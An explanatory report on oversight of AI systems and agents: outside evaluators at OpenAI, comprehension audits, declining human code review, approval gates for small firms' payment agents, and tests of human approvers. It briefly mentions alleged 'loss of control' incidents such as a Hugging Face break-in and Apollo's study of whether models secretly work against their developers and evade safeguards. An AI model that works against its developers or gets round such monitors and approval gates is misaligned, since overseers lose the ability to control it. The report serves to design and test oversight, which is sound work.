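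California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, may eventually supply some of the missing figures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The incidents are allegations, and several could have followed from a single approval or from none. Even a proven total would need to be compared with the number of proposals that OpenAI's reviewers examined.

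### What outside evaluators can stop

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work with a developer's internal systems for weeks or months. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and Amodei writes that the company has since begun working with some. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

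Each organisation has a limited task. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings.

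thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms. Six people will work on the assessment for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

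These rules protect readers against a misleadingly favourable report better than an ordinary confidentiality agreement would, but they still leave OpenAI with considerable control over the evidence. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

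All four organisations can report problems, but their published terms give them no veto over a release or a training run. OpenAI also chose them. An organisation that the developer hires can score at most 2 out of 3 for control on the previous section's grades for auditors' independence, and even an evaluator who takes no fee needs OpenAI's permission to return.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, also relies on the companies to police themselves. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a bad audit can embarrass a company but can't legally stop a release. OpenAI presents its four agreements as partly fulfilling the accord. thezvi accepts that they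 may, but argues that they fall short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access.

State laws could make outside checks compulsory. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can reveal that a developer ignored its own procedure, but most releases will be months old by then. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the audits will also have the main weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits.

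California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies that certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits. A developer refused certification would go without that defence but could still release the model. AB 1405, another California bill, would in its 2025 form set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it would give auditors no power over releases.

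Amodei's proposed federal law would go furthest by giving an outside regulator a veto, at least over releases. According to UA.News, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and the regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Developers would also have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally.

### Testing whether the approvers understand the work

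A developer's own approvers should understand a model better than outsiders do, but that is becoming less certain as AI systems write more of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an OpenAI researcher who is on record as barely looking at raw code anymore. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. In work classed as led by Claude, a person supervises and approves the results, but the definition doesn't require that person to understand them.

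Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes. By the end of the later period, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use.

People still reviewed about 80% of the accepted changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when projects with more contributors were given more weight. But reviewers left far fewer comments on particular lines. In early 2024, they left about four for every 1,000 lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 36% of its earlier level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others.

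Much of this decline could come from reviewers spreading the same attention over more code, without becoming careless. Regular contributors submitted 2.83 times as much code per quarter by the end of the study. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. The match is rough because the figures for code growth and comment rate describe different groups. Automatically generated files also count as code in the study, and they may need few comments. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention. The data come from public projects, so conditions inside OpenAI or Anthropic may be better or worse.

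AI reviewers don't fully make up for missing human attention. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied changes to the files that give coding agents their instructions. In 109 (78%) of the 139 changes that contained AI-written instructions and were reviewed by both people and AI, the AI review missed at least one substantive problem that a person caught. The comparison covers AI reviews as projects currently use them, so a system built for this task might do better.

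Bodkin and colleagues propose a direct test of understanding, which they call a comprehension audit. It would work as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the team.
2. They call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has much time to study.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
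4. For each important aspect, at least one person must show an adequate understanding. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a model that the whole field fails to understand.
5. The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem.

A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything.

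One of the paper's invented examples shows what ordinary checks might miss. A team has built software that tests versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Every code change has been reviewed, and all the automatic tests pass. The team leader tells the auditors that the software excludes any test run that stops early. In fact, it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a version that didn't finish its tests could be chosen as the best. Nobody present knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

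If auditors choose work at random and a share f of it would fail, n audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 22 audits, the chance of finding a failure is 90% if 10% of the work would fail, and 68% if 5% would. Random audits are better for detecting that a whole organisation has lost track of its work than for checking the most important change.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two auditors and 22 audits. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the work of training the auditors and giving them access. The pilot would test whether the two auditors agree on at least 90% of their grades. It could not show whether the method works, because if the audits found no failures, the staff might understand everything or the auditors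 might be asking the wrong questions. The grading rules are also immature, and few organisations have the expertise to apply them.

Even a successful pilot would not solve the problem of self-interest. In another invented example, an engineer under deadline pressure can't justify excluding a bad test result from a report on a model awaiting release. The team still passes, with recommendations, because the engineer understands the work and the mistake is one of scientific judgement. An executive who fully understands a model's risks but wants the revenue would also pass. Under the paper's proposal, the developer's own leadership is responsible for enforcing a pause, while the auditors monitor whether the developer complies. The audit becomes an outside veto only if a law or regulator backs it, and Bodkin and colleagues support such backing.

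### The case for deciding internally

Developers can act faster than an outside body. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities within days of the tests and announced it the next day. After the September incident, it built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

But the need for speed applies mainly to stopping. As with the five-person firm's payment card, a developer's staff could halt a training run on their own but need an outsider's consent to restart it. GPT-6.1 Astra had been on hold for at least seven weeks by 18 November, long enough for someone else to examine it. A slower release does have drawbacks, such as keeping a useful security tool from people who defend computer systems. An outsider unaffected by those drawbacks might refuse too readily, so any veto should require specific reasons and allow an appeal.

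Expertise is a stronger argument for letting developers approve their own models. They know how they trained a new model and where earlier versions failed, while Bodkin and colleagues allow two weeks just to familiarise an expert auditor with a company. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of a certifier not understanding the evidence. This is a good reason for staff to supply evidence and answer questions, but it doesn't follow that they should have the only vote. The argument is also weaker if staff no longer read much of the code.

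Outside reviewers increase the risk that a model or a training method leaks. Apollo's terms are one compromise, since OpenAI can remove secrets from a report but can't suppress its conclusions. An outside approver wouldn't need to publish even that much, perhaps only a decision and the claims it is based on. The approver would still have to see sensitive material, and thieves could target the approver as well as the developer.

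Competition makes these arguments harder to settle. If only one developer accepts an outside veto, it may lose ground to the others, which is close to Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. OpenAI now proposes common standards that would require every company to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set capability limit. InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A regulator could use such a limit to block a release only if someone independent could repeat the measurement.

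## What to do when no independent approver is available

A large AI developer could find an outside approver if a law required one, but a small firm sometimes can't. At the five-person firm, the owner may be the only person without a stake in a payment to the manager, and the owner may be out of phone range. A firm should therefore write a fallback gate in advance, which is a weaker gate to use when the required independent approver is missing. Otherwise, the person who wants the action will decide what happens.

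### Five choices, in order

The firm should go down this list and stop at the first choice that it can live with.

1. Refuse the action if the firm can do without it. A 2% discount for paying early is rarely worth a payment that nobody independent has read.
2. Postpone it until the approver returns. The manager's $1,200 travel claim can wait a week.
3. Shrink it or make it reversible. The firm could pay a tenth of an invoice now, release the new shop to a few customers, or hide old records instead of deleting them.
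4. Borrow an approver from outside, such as a bookkeeper who has no stake in the action and knows enough to judge it.
5. Allow self-approval, but with a delay, a notice to somebody outside and a full record.

The first two choices stop every wrong action, but they also hold back good requests. The third limits the damage by paying only a tenth of the amount at first. The 11 wrong actions that get through self-approval cost $52,800 a year at $4,800 each. Paying a tenth would put $5,280 at risk, and the rest would go through the normal gate when the owner returned. The firm also needs a daily cap so that the agent can't send ten "first instalments" in a row.

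Borrowing an approver comes fourth because it costs money and outsiders know less about the work. But unlike self-approval, it gives the firm a judgement from someone with no stake in the action.

### Stripe's rule for one-person accounts

The payments company Stripe lets a business hold sensitive actions, such as refunds, until a reviewer approves them. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, users can't approve their own requests, so a sole trader has no one to approve theirs. On an account with one member, Stripe accepts two-party rules only for actions that come from an "agent-tagged" key. A key is a password that a program uses to give Stripe instructions, and the tag marks it as an AI agent's. Stripe explains that the agent's key is "an independent actor from the administrator of the account".

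Suppose a sole trader's agent tries to pay a supplier. Instead of making the payment, Stripe returns an error and creates an approval request, to which the agent can attach a reason. The owner opens the request in a browser or the phone app. If the owner approves, Stripe completes the payment automatically. If the owner refuses, nothing changes. The request expires if nobody answers within 14 days.

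Stripe supplies default rules of this kind for an agent's refunds, subscription cancellations, payouts, transfers, outbound payments and currency conversions. The owner can add a limit on the amount, or on how many requests the agent may make in a given time. The second limit would catch 50 refunds sent one by one. Stripe emails reviewers only if a rule lists them individually, so a sole trader who selects the role "Administrator" instead may not notice a request for days.

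Fourteen days is a long time for a payment when the facts behind it can change within the hour. Sequence, another service that lets agents move money, denies a request if nobody answers within 24 hours. It texts and emails the owner an approval link, and also gives the link to the agent, which can show it in the chat. Since the agent can open the link too, opening it must not be enough to approve the payment.

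#### What protection remains

Stripe's rule gives a sole trader the protection of self-approval, which cuts wrong actions from 20 a year to 11 in the firm's figures. The rule also helps if a thief copies the agent's key, because the thief would still need the owner's login to release a payment.

Stripe's description of the agent as an independent actor applies only when the mistake is the agent's own. An owner who believes a forged letter will tell the agent to pay the new account and then confirm the payment.

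The owner can also make the same payment by hand without approval, and so can a thief who has the owner's login. The approval rule doesn't apply to programs that use an ordinary key either, so the owner should never give an agent such a key.

Many sole traders can accept these gaps, but someone who holds customers' deposits or owes money to creditors should not.

#### Adding one outsider to the account

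A sole trader who adds a bookkeeper to the account no longer has a one-person account, so Stripe will accept rules that cover the owner's own actions. Some settings matter more than others:

- The rule should name the bookkeeper. If it accepted anyone with the role "Analyst", the owner could invite a second login of their own with that role.
- Another rule should hold any change to the approval rules. Without it, the owner can delete a rule at any time.
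- Further rules should hold new bank accounts and invitations to new administrators.

Two gaps remain. Removing a team member isn't on Stripe's list of actions that a rule can hold, so the owner may still be able to remove the bookkeeper. Stripe can also hold payouts, transfers and outbound payments only when an agent's key starts them, so the bookkeeper can block the owner's refund but not a payout that the owner makes by hand. For that, the firm would need a bank that requires two people to authorise a payment.

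### Rules that tighten at once and loosen slowly

People who must approve their own requests can still set limits on themselves in advance. These limits are useful only if they hold when people want to break them.

British gambling companies must let customers set deposit limits. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* gives the full wording that applies from 30 September 2026. When a customer lowers a limit, the company must apply the change immediately, unless a technical failure prevents it. When a customer asks for a higher limit, the old one stays in place until the company has waited at least 24 hours and the customer has then confirmed the request.

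According to the law firm Bird & Bird, companies once had only to "take all reasonable steps" to follow this procedure for limit increases, but following it is now an absolute obligation. The stricter duty matters because the company enforcing the limit earns more when customers raise it.

The second confirmation is as important as the delay. If the higher limit took effect automatically after the delay, one impulsive request would raise it unless the customer remembered to cancel. The firm could apply the same rule to its agent's spending limit. The manager could lower the limit from $5,000 to $1,000 in seconds, but raising it again would take a day and a fresh confirmation.

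Customers can also set several deposit limits at once, and the strictest applies. With limits of £10 a day and £100 a week, a customer can deposit at most £70 a week. A sign-off gate with overlapping rules should work the same way, so that nobody can weaken a strict rule by adding a generous one.

The Commission requires limits to cover a customer's whole account, but a limit at one company doesn't apply to accounts at other companies. Similarly, a control on the agent doesn't apply to payments people make by hand.

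#### Apple's delay for stolen phones

Apple's Stolen Device Protection uses a delay against thieves. Without it, a thief who has watched someone type their passcode and then steals the phone could change the owner's password and lock them out. With it on, anyone making such a change must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass a second scan, according to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*. During that hour the owner can mark the phone as lost, which the thief can't reverse with the passcode (Apple, 2025).

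Away from familiar places, the delay also applies to turning the protection off, adding a new face or fingerprint, and changing the list of trusted devices. Without the delay, a thief could use these changes to bypass the protection, for example by adding their own face and then passing the scans.

By default, none of these protections applies in familiar places such as home or work, and the phone may end the delay early when it detects that it has arrived at one. The default therefore helps more against a stranger in a bar than against a colleague who knows the passcode. Users can set the delay to apply everywhere. The firm should likewise not exempt requests made from the office, because the manager works there.

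The delay also slows down honest users. University System of New Hampshire's *Mobile* asks people who bring a phone to its help desk to switch the protection off at least an hour before they arrive, because staff can't troubleshoot the phone properly while it's on. Some will probably forget to switch it back on. A gate that lets someone loosen a rule for a repair should restore the rule automatically at a set time.

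The British and Apple delays do little to stop a manager who is stealing from the firm and willing to wait. The manager can request the higher limit one day and confirm it the next, unless the approval process also notifies someone who can refuse.

#### Why the delay must protect itself

Suppose every payment has to wait for D hours. Someone who wants to pay sooner can change the rule first, which takes R hours, and then pay under the new rule after D′ hours. The wait that the gate really imposes is the shorter of the two routes:

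real wait = min(D, R + D′)

If payments wait 72 hours but the manager can cut the wait to zero after 24 hours, as under the British rule, a payment can go out after 24 hours. To keep the full 72 hours, the firm has to delay any cut to the wait by at least 72 hours too.

The same applies to every other change that would weaken the approval requirement. The manager could raise the amount above which the requirement applies, replace the outsider's email address with her own, or issue the agent an ordinary key. Each of these changes should take effect only after a delay as long as the wait it would let someone avoid.

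Someone else also has to run the gate. Gambling companies enforce their customers' limits, and Apple's software enforces the one-hour delay. A sole trader who runs the gate on their own server can edit the code, and one who is the only administrator of their Stripe account can delete the rule in a minute. They could give the administrator's login to their accountant, but then the accountant could lock them out of their own business. It is better to require both people's approval to loosen a rule and let either of them tighten it.

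### Emergency access with later review

Some actions can't wait, and shutting the whole system down can also do harm. Suppose the firm's shop sells medical supplies, and at 2 a.m. a fault starts sending orders to the wrong clinics. Taking the shop offline would stop the wrong deliveries, but some clinics need their orders by morning. Only the engineer is awake, and the agent has a repair ready.

Emergency access lets the engineer approve the repair alone, on condition that somebody else reviews it afterwards. The gate could handle it like this:

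1. The engineer writes down what is wrong and why it can't wait.
2. The gate sends this note and the exact change to the owner and an outside reviewer.
3. The agent receives a credential that works for this one repair and expires after an hour.
4. The software saves the previous version of the shop, so that anyone on duty can restore it.
5. Somebody other than the engineer reviews the repair by the end of the next working day. Until they do, the engineer can't use emergency access again.

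The later review can't prevent the first mistake. If the firm sent every request through this route, the same 11 wrong actions a year would go ahead, and the review would only help somebody discover them sooner. Emergency access is therefore much safer for a reversible software repair than for a payment that could go to a thief. It should never cover payments to the person using it.

The firm should also count how often people use emergency access. If the engineer needs it every week, the problem is more the lack of a night-time approver than emergencies.

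### Substitute controls for small organisations

Auditors often meet companies too small to divide duties properly. In January 2009, the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, published staff guidance on the problem, *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. It has one chapter on managers who override controls and another on dividing duties and the alternatives.

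Small companies have some advantages. Their processes tend to be simpler and their senior managers more involved in daily work, according to the business press report *PCAOB to Auditors* (2009). One hypothetical case in the guidance it describes covers the finance chief's role in reconciling a small company's books with its bank statements. A finance chief who knows most of the suppliers may notice a strange payment that would go unnoticed in a large company's accounts.

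The same closeness creates the main weakness. According to Compliance Week, the guidance warns that closely involved senior managers, with few layers of management around them, have more opportunities to override controls or misstate the accounts. The manager's review therefore works as a substitute for divided duties when other people make the requests, but not when the manager does.

At the five-person firm, the bank should send statements straight to the owner, who compares them with the gate's log every Friday. The bookkeeper should check the owner's own payments the same way. For a sole trader, an outsider has to do all the checking, and adds very little if they see only what the sole trader chooses to forward.

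These reviews usually find a bad payment after the money has gone. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasizes preventing problems. A small firm can often do this without a second person. It can ask the bank for a daily limit, keep a fixed list of payees and give the agent an account that never holds more than a week's spending. If that account holds $3,000, a bad payment can't lose more than that.

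### How Delaware law treats self-dealing

A director who sells a building to their own company has a stake on both sides of the deal. According to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 144*, a nineteenth-century rule made such a deal void or voidable because of the conflict alone. Section 144 of Delaware's company law, which governs many large American companies, provides a way around that rule.

Under the current Delaware Code, nobody can win damages or a court order against a director because of the conflict if one of three conditions holds:

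1. Directors without a stake approve the deal by a majority, knowing the material facts, in good faith and without gross negligence.
2. Stockholders without a stake approve it by a majority of the votes they cast. They must be informed and free from coercion.
3. The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

Delaware law treats these conditions as alternatives, but the third matters most when the first two fail. *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls the third condition the "Fairness Fallback".

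The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), signed that March, changed the first condition. The old text required approval by a majority of the directors with no stake in the deal, however few they were, so on its face one director could be enough. Now, if most of the board has a stake, a committee of at least two directors with no stake must approve or recommend the deal.

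The amendment also covers deals with a controlling stockholder, such as someone who owns most of the voting shares. For most such deals, approval by an independent committee or by the other stockholders is enough. If the controlling stockholder is buying out all the others to take the company private, the deal needs both approvals or must pass the fairness test. WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) reports that the state's highest court upheld the changes in February 2026.

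#### Who counts as independent

Delaware's definition of a stake includes avoiding a loss as well as making a gain, so it would cover the manager who wants to delete the record of her own mistake. Family, financial, professional and employment ties can also disqualify a director if they would reasonably be expected to impair the director's judgement.

The law allows a person with a stake in a decision to nominate the director who approves it, and does not treat the nomination alone as evidence against the director's independence. The pollution audits in Gujarat are a reason for a small firm to be stricter and keep the requester out of the choice of approver.

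Under Delaware law, when a current director wants the company to pay the costs of a lawsuit, directors who aren't involved in the case normally decide. If there are none, an independent lawyer can decide in a written opinion. The lawyer acts as an outside approver, and the opinion leaves a record that others can examine.

#### What a fairness test can do for a gate

A fairness test usually comes after the deal, and it may take years. In *Gesoff v. IIC Industries*, a 2006 decision available from Justia, a controlling stockholder had bought out a subsidiary's other owners. After a trial in May 2005 and further argument in February 2006, the court found the process gravely unfair and the price plainly unfair. It could award damages only because somebody sued and it could work out a fair value.

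Nobody will go to court over a $4,800 invoice, but the firm can still borrow the idea by requiring a self-approver to collect, before the action runs, whatever an outsider would need to judge it later. If the manager has to approve a payment to a supplier she partly owns, the record should state her share, include quotes from two unrelated suppliers and explain why the payment couldn't wait. A named outsider should then read the record and be able to demand repayment. A sole director who owns the whole company has no independent director or stockholder to ask, so fairness is the only one of Delaware's conditions left to meet.

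According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, conflicted deals can sometimes get approval afterward, but those involving a controlling stockholder, who has the most power over the company, need approval beforehand. The firm could apply the same principle by refusing emergency access to anyone who can edit the gate's rules.

These legal rules determine who can be sued, and a bad deal can go through even when everyone follows them. They also don't cover an agent that misreads a digit, because both parties to the payment may be honest.

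### Comparing the safeguards

The firm's figures make it possible to put the main options side by side. Suppose an outsider receives a notice of each pending action and needs 48 hours on average to find a problem. Under the constant-rate formula for discovery, a 24-hour wait leaves e^(−24/48), or about 61%, of the wrong actions undiscovered:

11 × 0.61 = 6.7

| Gate | Wrong actions a year |
|---|---|
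| Self-approval | 11 |
| Self-approval, and the requester reads the request again the next day | 10.6 |
| Self-approval, then a 24-hour wait with notice to the outsider | 6.7 |
| Both of these additions to self-approval | 6.5 |
| Requester and an independent second approver | 4.4 |
| Requester, second approver, then a 24-hour wait with notice | 2.7 at best |

The figure of 4.4 is based on the assumption that the two approvers' misses are unrelated, and the figure of 2.7 on the assumption that the outsider finds problems just as easily after two people have missed them. The second assumption is optimistic, because the remaining errors will tend to be harder to find. If the outsider could recognise none of them, the wait would add nothing and the figure would stay at 4.4.

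The estimate of 6.7 wrong actions going ahead also depends on the outsider reading all 1,000 notices a year with equal care. If the firm sent notices only for the 100 most dangerous requests, which include eight of the 11 wrong actions, 7.9 wrong actions would go ahead. That may still be the better choice, because an outsider who gets four notices a day will probably stop opening them.

#### When the wait beats the second approver

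With the original assumptions, the second approver is clearly better. Fairly small changes can reverse the order.

| Change in the assumptions | Wait with notice | Second approver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| The wait lasts 48 hours | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| The outsider needs 24 hours on average | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| The approvers' misses have a correlation of 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| The second approver catches none of the requester's own bad requests | 6.7 | 7.4 |
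| Both of the last two | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| The outsider can recognise only half of the wrong actions | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| The outsider needs 30 days on average | 10.6 | 4.4 |

If nothing else changes, the wait becomes the better choice once it lasts longer than about 44 hours, the outsider's average falls below about 26 hours, or the correlation between the two approvers' misses rises above about 0.63. The correlation could plausibly be that high for two colleagues who sit together and trust the same documents.

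The second approver's knowledge matters a great deal. If their misses are unrelated to the requester's, a second approver who stops 40% to 60% of the requester's own bad requests works much better than the 24-hour wait. The advantage disappears only if they stop fewer than about one in seven of those requests. A junior employee who never refuses the manager could easily fall below that rate, in which case the firm would do better to send a notice to its bookkeeper.

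Before relying on a wait, the firm should find out how soon the outsider opens the notices.

#### When people choose the weaker gate

The comparison changes again if the fallback applies only on days when the second approver is away. Suppose that is one working day in five. If wrong requests were spread evenly across working days and the firm used plain self-approval on those days, 5.7 wrong actions a year would go ahead.

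But requesters can choose when to ask. If they saved all five of their own bad requests for a day when the approver was away, the total would rise to 8.1. With a 24-hour wait and a notice as the fallback, it would be 5.7. If the firm postponed every request until the approver returned, it would stay at 4.4.

Not every bad request is deliberate, so the true effect of this timing is probably smaller. It is still a good reason to try postponing a request before allowing self-approval, and to keep the approver's holidays out of the shared calendar where possible. The firm should also count how many of each person's requests arrive on days when the approver is away. If the approver is away one day in five and someone makes half their requests on those days, that person deserves a closer look.

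## Testing whether the gate works

The comparison of waits and second approvers rests on assumptions about things like how often people miss a bad request. A firm can replace some of these assumptions with measurements by submitting harmless fake requests (seeded errors). It can also find problems in the gate's ordinary records, though these are easier to misread.

### Fake weapons in airport baggage

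Airports have tested baggage screeners with seeded errors for more than 20 years. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If not, staff inspect the bag further.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software added fakes to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew the airport was monitoring them this way.

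The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on the fake images were also better at finding the real items, so the fakes measured a useful skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. Some fake images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot.

Scores rose over the four years, and once the average approached 90%, the tests became worse at telling screeners apart. Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. They also had no data on false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would have got a perfect score.

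AI developers have tested their automatic monitors with planted errors. But according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what those monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues propose counting the planted errors that get past both the software and the people. They work at Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, so they may benefit if such tests become standard. But the idea has precedents outside AI. For example, American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

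### Inserting a seeded error safely

A seeded error must not be able to cause a real action. In its tester study, Anthropic changed only the text of a prompt. Doing the same in a working gate could lead an approver to release a real action that they had never read, so the firm's gate should create a separate request that the payment software cannot execute.

Some other precautions matter too:

- The approver and the agent must not be able to see which requests are fake.
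- Fake requests must not send notices to real suppliers or change the firm's accounts.
- Someone must be on call to stop an approver who takes a fake seriously from freezing the bank account.
- The gate should reveal the test as soon as the approver answers, and the log should label it afterwards.

Self-approval needs a different test, because requesters will notice a payment they never asked for. When the manager asks the agent to pay an invoice, the gate could first show a copy of the proposal with one digit of the account number changed. Once the manager answers, the gate reveals the test and shows the real proposal for a new decision, as the airport's software shows the bag again.

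Seeded errors measure how well requesters catch the agent's mistakes. They can't show whether requesters would approve their own bad requests, because the requesters never wanted the planted errors. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often self-approval would miss the firm's five bad requests that came from the requesters themselves. They can test how a second approver responds to such requests, for example with a false expenses claim in the manager's name. The manager should agree to this in advance, because the approver may briefly believe the manager is stealing.

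#### How often, and whether to tell people

Thirty seeded errors a year would be about 3% of the firm's requests, close to the airport's rate. They should arrive at random, on average every eight working days. If each took 6.4 minutes to check, as a hospital double check did, they would take about three hours a year.

Adding many more fake requests would make the tests less realistic. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, about 34% of the commands were threats. Players knew to look for them and still missed a third. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command without warning, and 86% missed it. The commands and time pressure also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of frequency alone. But a firm shouldn't assume that people who catch frequent, expected fakes will catch rare, real threats.

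Approvers should know that the firm uses seeded errors, but not when they will arrive or what they will contain. Staff who discover a secret test may stop trusting the gate's owner, and knowing about the tests may also keep approvers alert. But people behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how well approvers detect real errors.

The firm can partly correct for this by running an occasional covert test, like the airport's smuggled items. With the owner's permission, the bookkeeper could post a forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank details. Payments to the new account must be impossible during the test. Covert tests also discourage approvers from dismissing every suspicious request as another fake.

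### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the firm inserts 30 seeded errors and approvers catch them all. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)³⁰

When p is 10%, the chance is about 4%. A perfect score therefore rules out a miss rate above roughly 10% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 8%. By the **rule of three**, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n tests with no misses.

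| Miss rate the firm wants to rule out | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss | Years at 30 tests a year, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 1 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 2 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 10 |

The firm would need about 300 tests with no misses to support a claim of 1%. If it ran them all in one year, almost a quarter of the requests approvers read would be fake.

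Bad gates are much easier to expose. If approvers miss 40% of errors, the rate assumed in the firm's figures, five tests have a 92% chance of revealing at least one miss. So although a small firm can't prove that its gate is excellent, it can quickly find out if the gate is poor.

These calculations treat the tests as independent and equally hard. If 20 of the 30 tests involve an obviously wrong amount and only ten involve a forged letter, catching all ten forgeries is still consistent with a miss rate of about 26% for forged letters.

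Thirty tests are also too few to rank the approvers fairly. At the airport, each screener needed about 100 tests before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Experts recommend at least 80% when a score can affect someone's job, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 tests. The firm should use its results to improve the gate, not to punish people for each miss, because they could protect themselves by refusing every unusual request.

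### What the gate's records can and cannot show

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request, from opening it to answering | Some approvals are too fast for the approver to have read the documents | Whether a slow approver was reading or on the phone |
| Queue age, or how long the oldest unanswered request has waited | Requests arrive faster than people answer them, or an approver is away | Whether the answers are right |
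| Refusal rate, or the share of requests that approvers refuse | A sudden change in the agent's work or an approver's habits | Whether the refusals were justified |
| Disagreement, or how often two approvers' first answers differ | Whether the approvers ever reach different conclusions | Which of them was right |
| Cancellations during the wait | Somebody reads at least some of the notices | Whether a quiet month means that nothing was wrong |
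| Emergency overrides, as a number and a share of all actions | How often people go around the normal gate | Whether the emergencies were real |
| Harm found later | Real errors that got through | Errors that nobody has discovered |

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect and one of the least informative. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) warns that a high rate doesn't demonstrate informed oversight, and it doesn't demonstrate carelessness either. In about one month in five, the firm's agent will make no bad requests, so a perfect approver and one who never reads anything would both approve 100%.

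Asking approvers how sure they are doesn't show whether the gate works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident even when they missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

Disagreement between approvers is more useful if the gate collects their answers separately. If the firm's two approvers make unrelated errors at the rates assumed earlier, they will disagree about 49 times a year, or roughly once a week. If they go three months without disagreeing, one may be copying the other or they may share blind spots.

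Some disagreement between approvers reflects different attitudes to risk. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model rate 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 safe and the "cautious" one 45. Real people may differ more or less, but a firm whose approvers often disagree should check whether its rules are clear before deciding that someone is careless.

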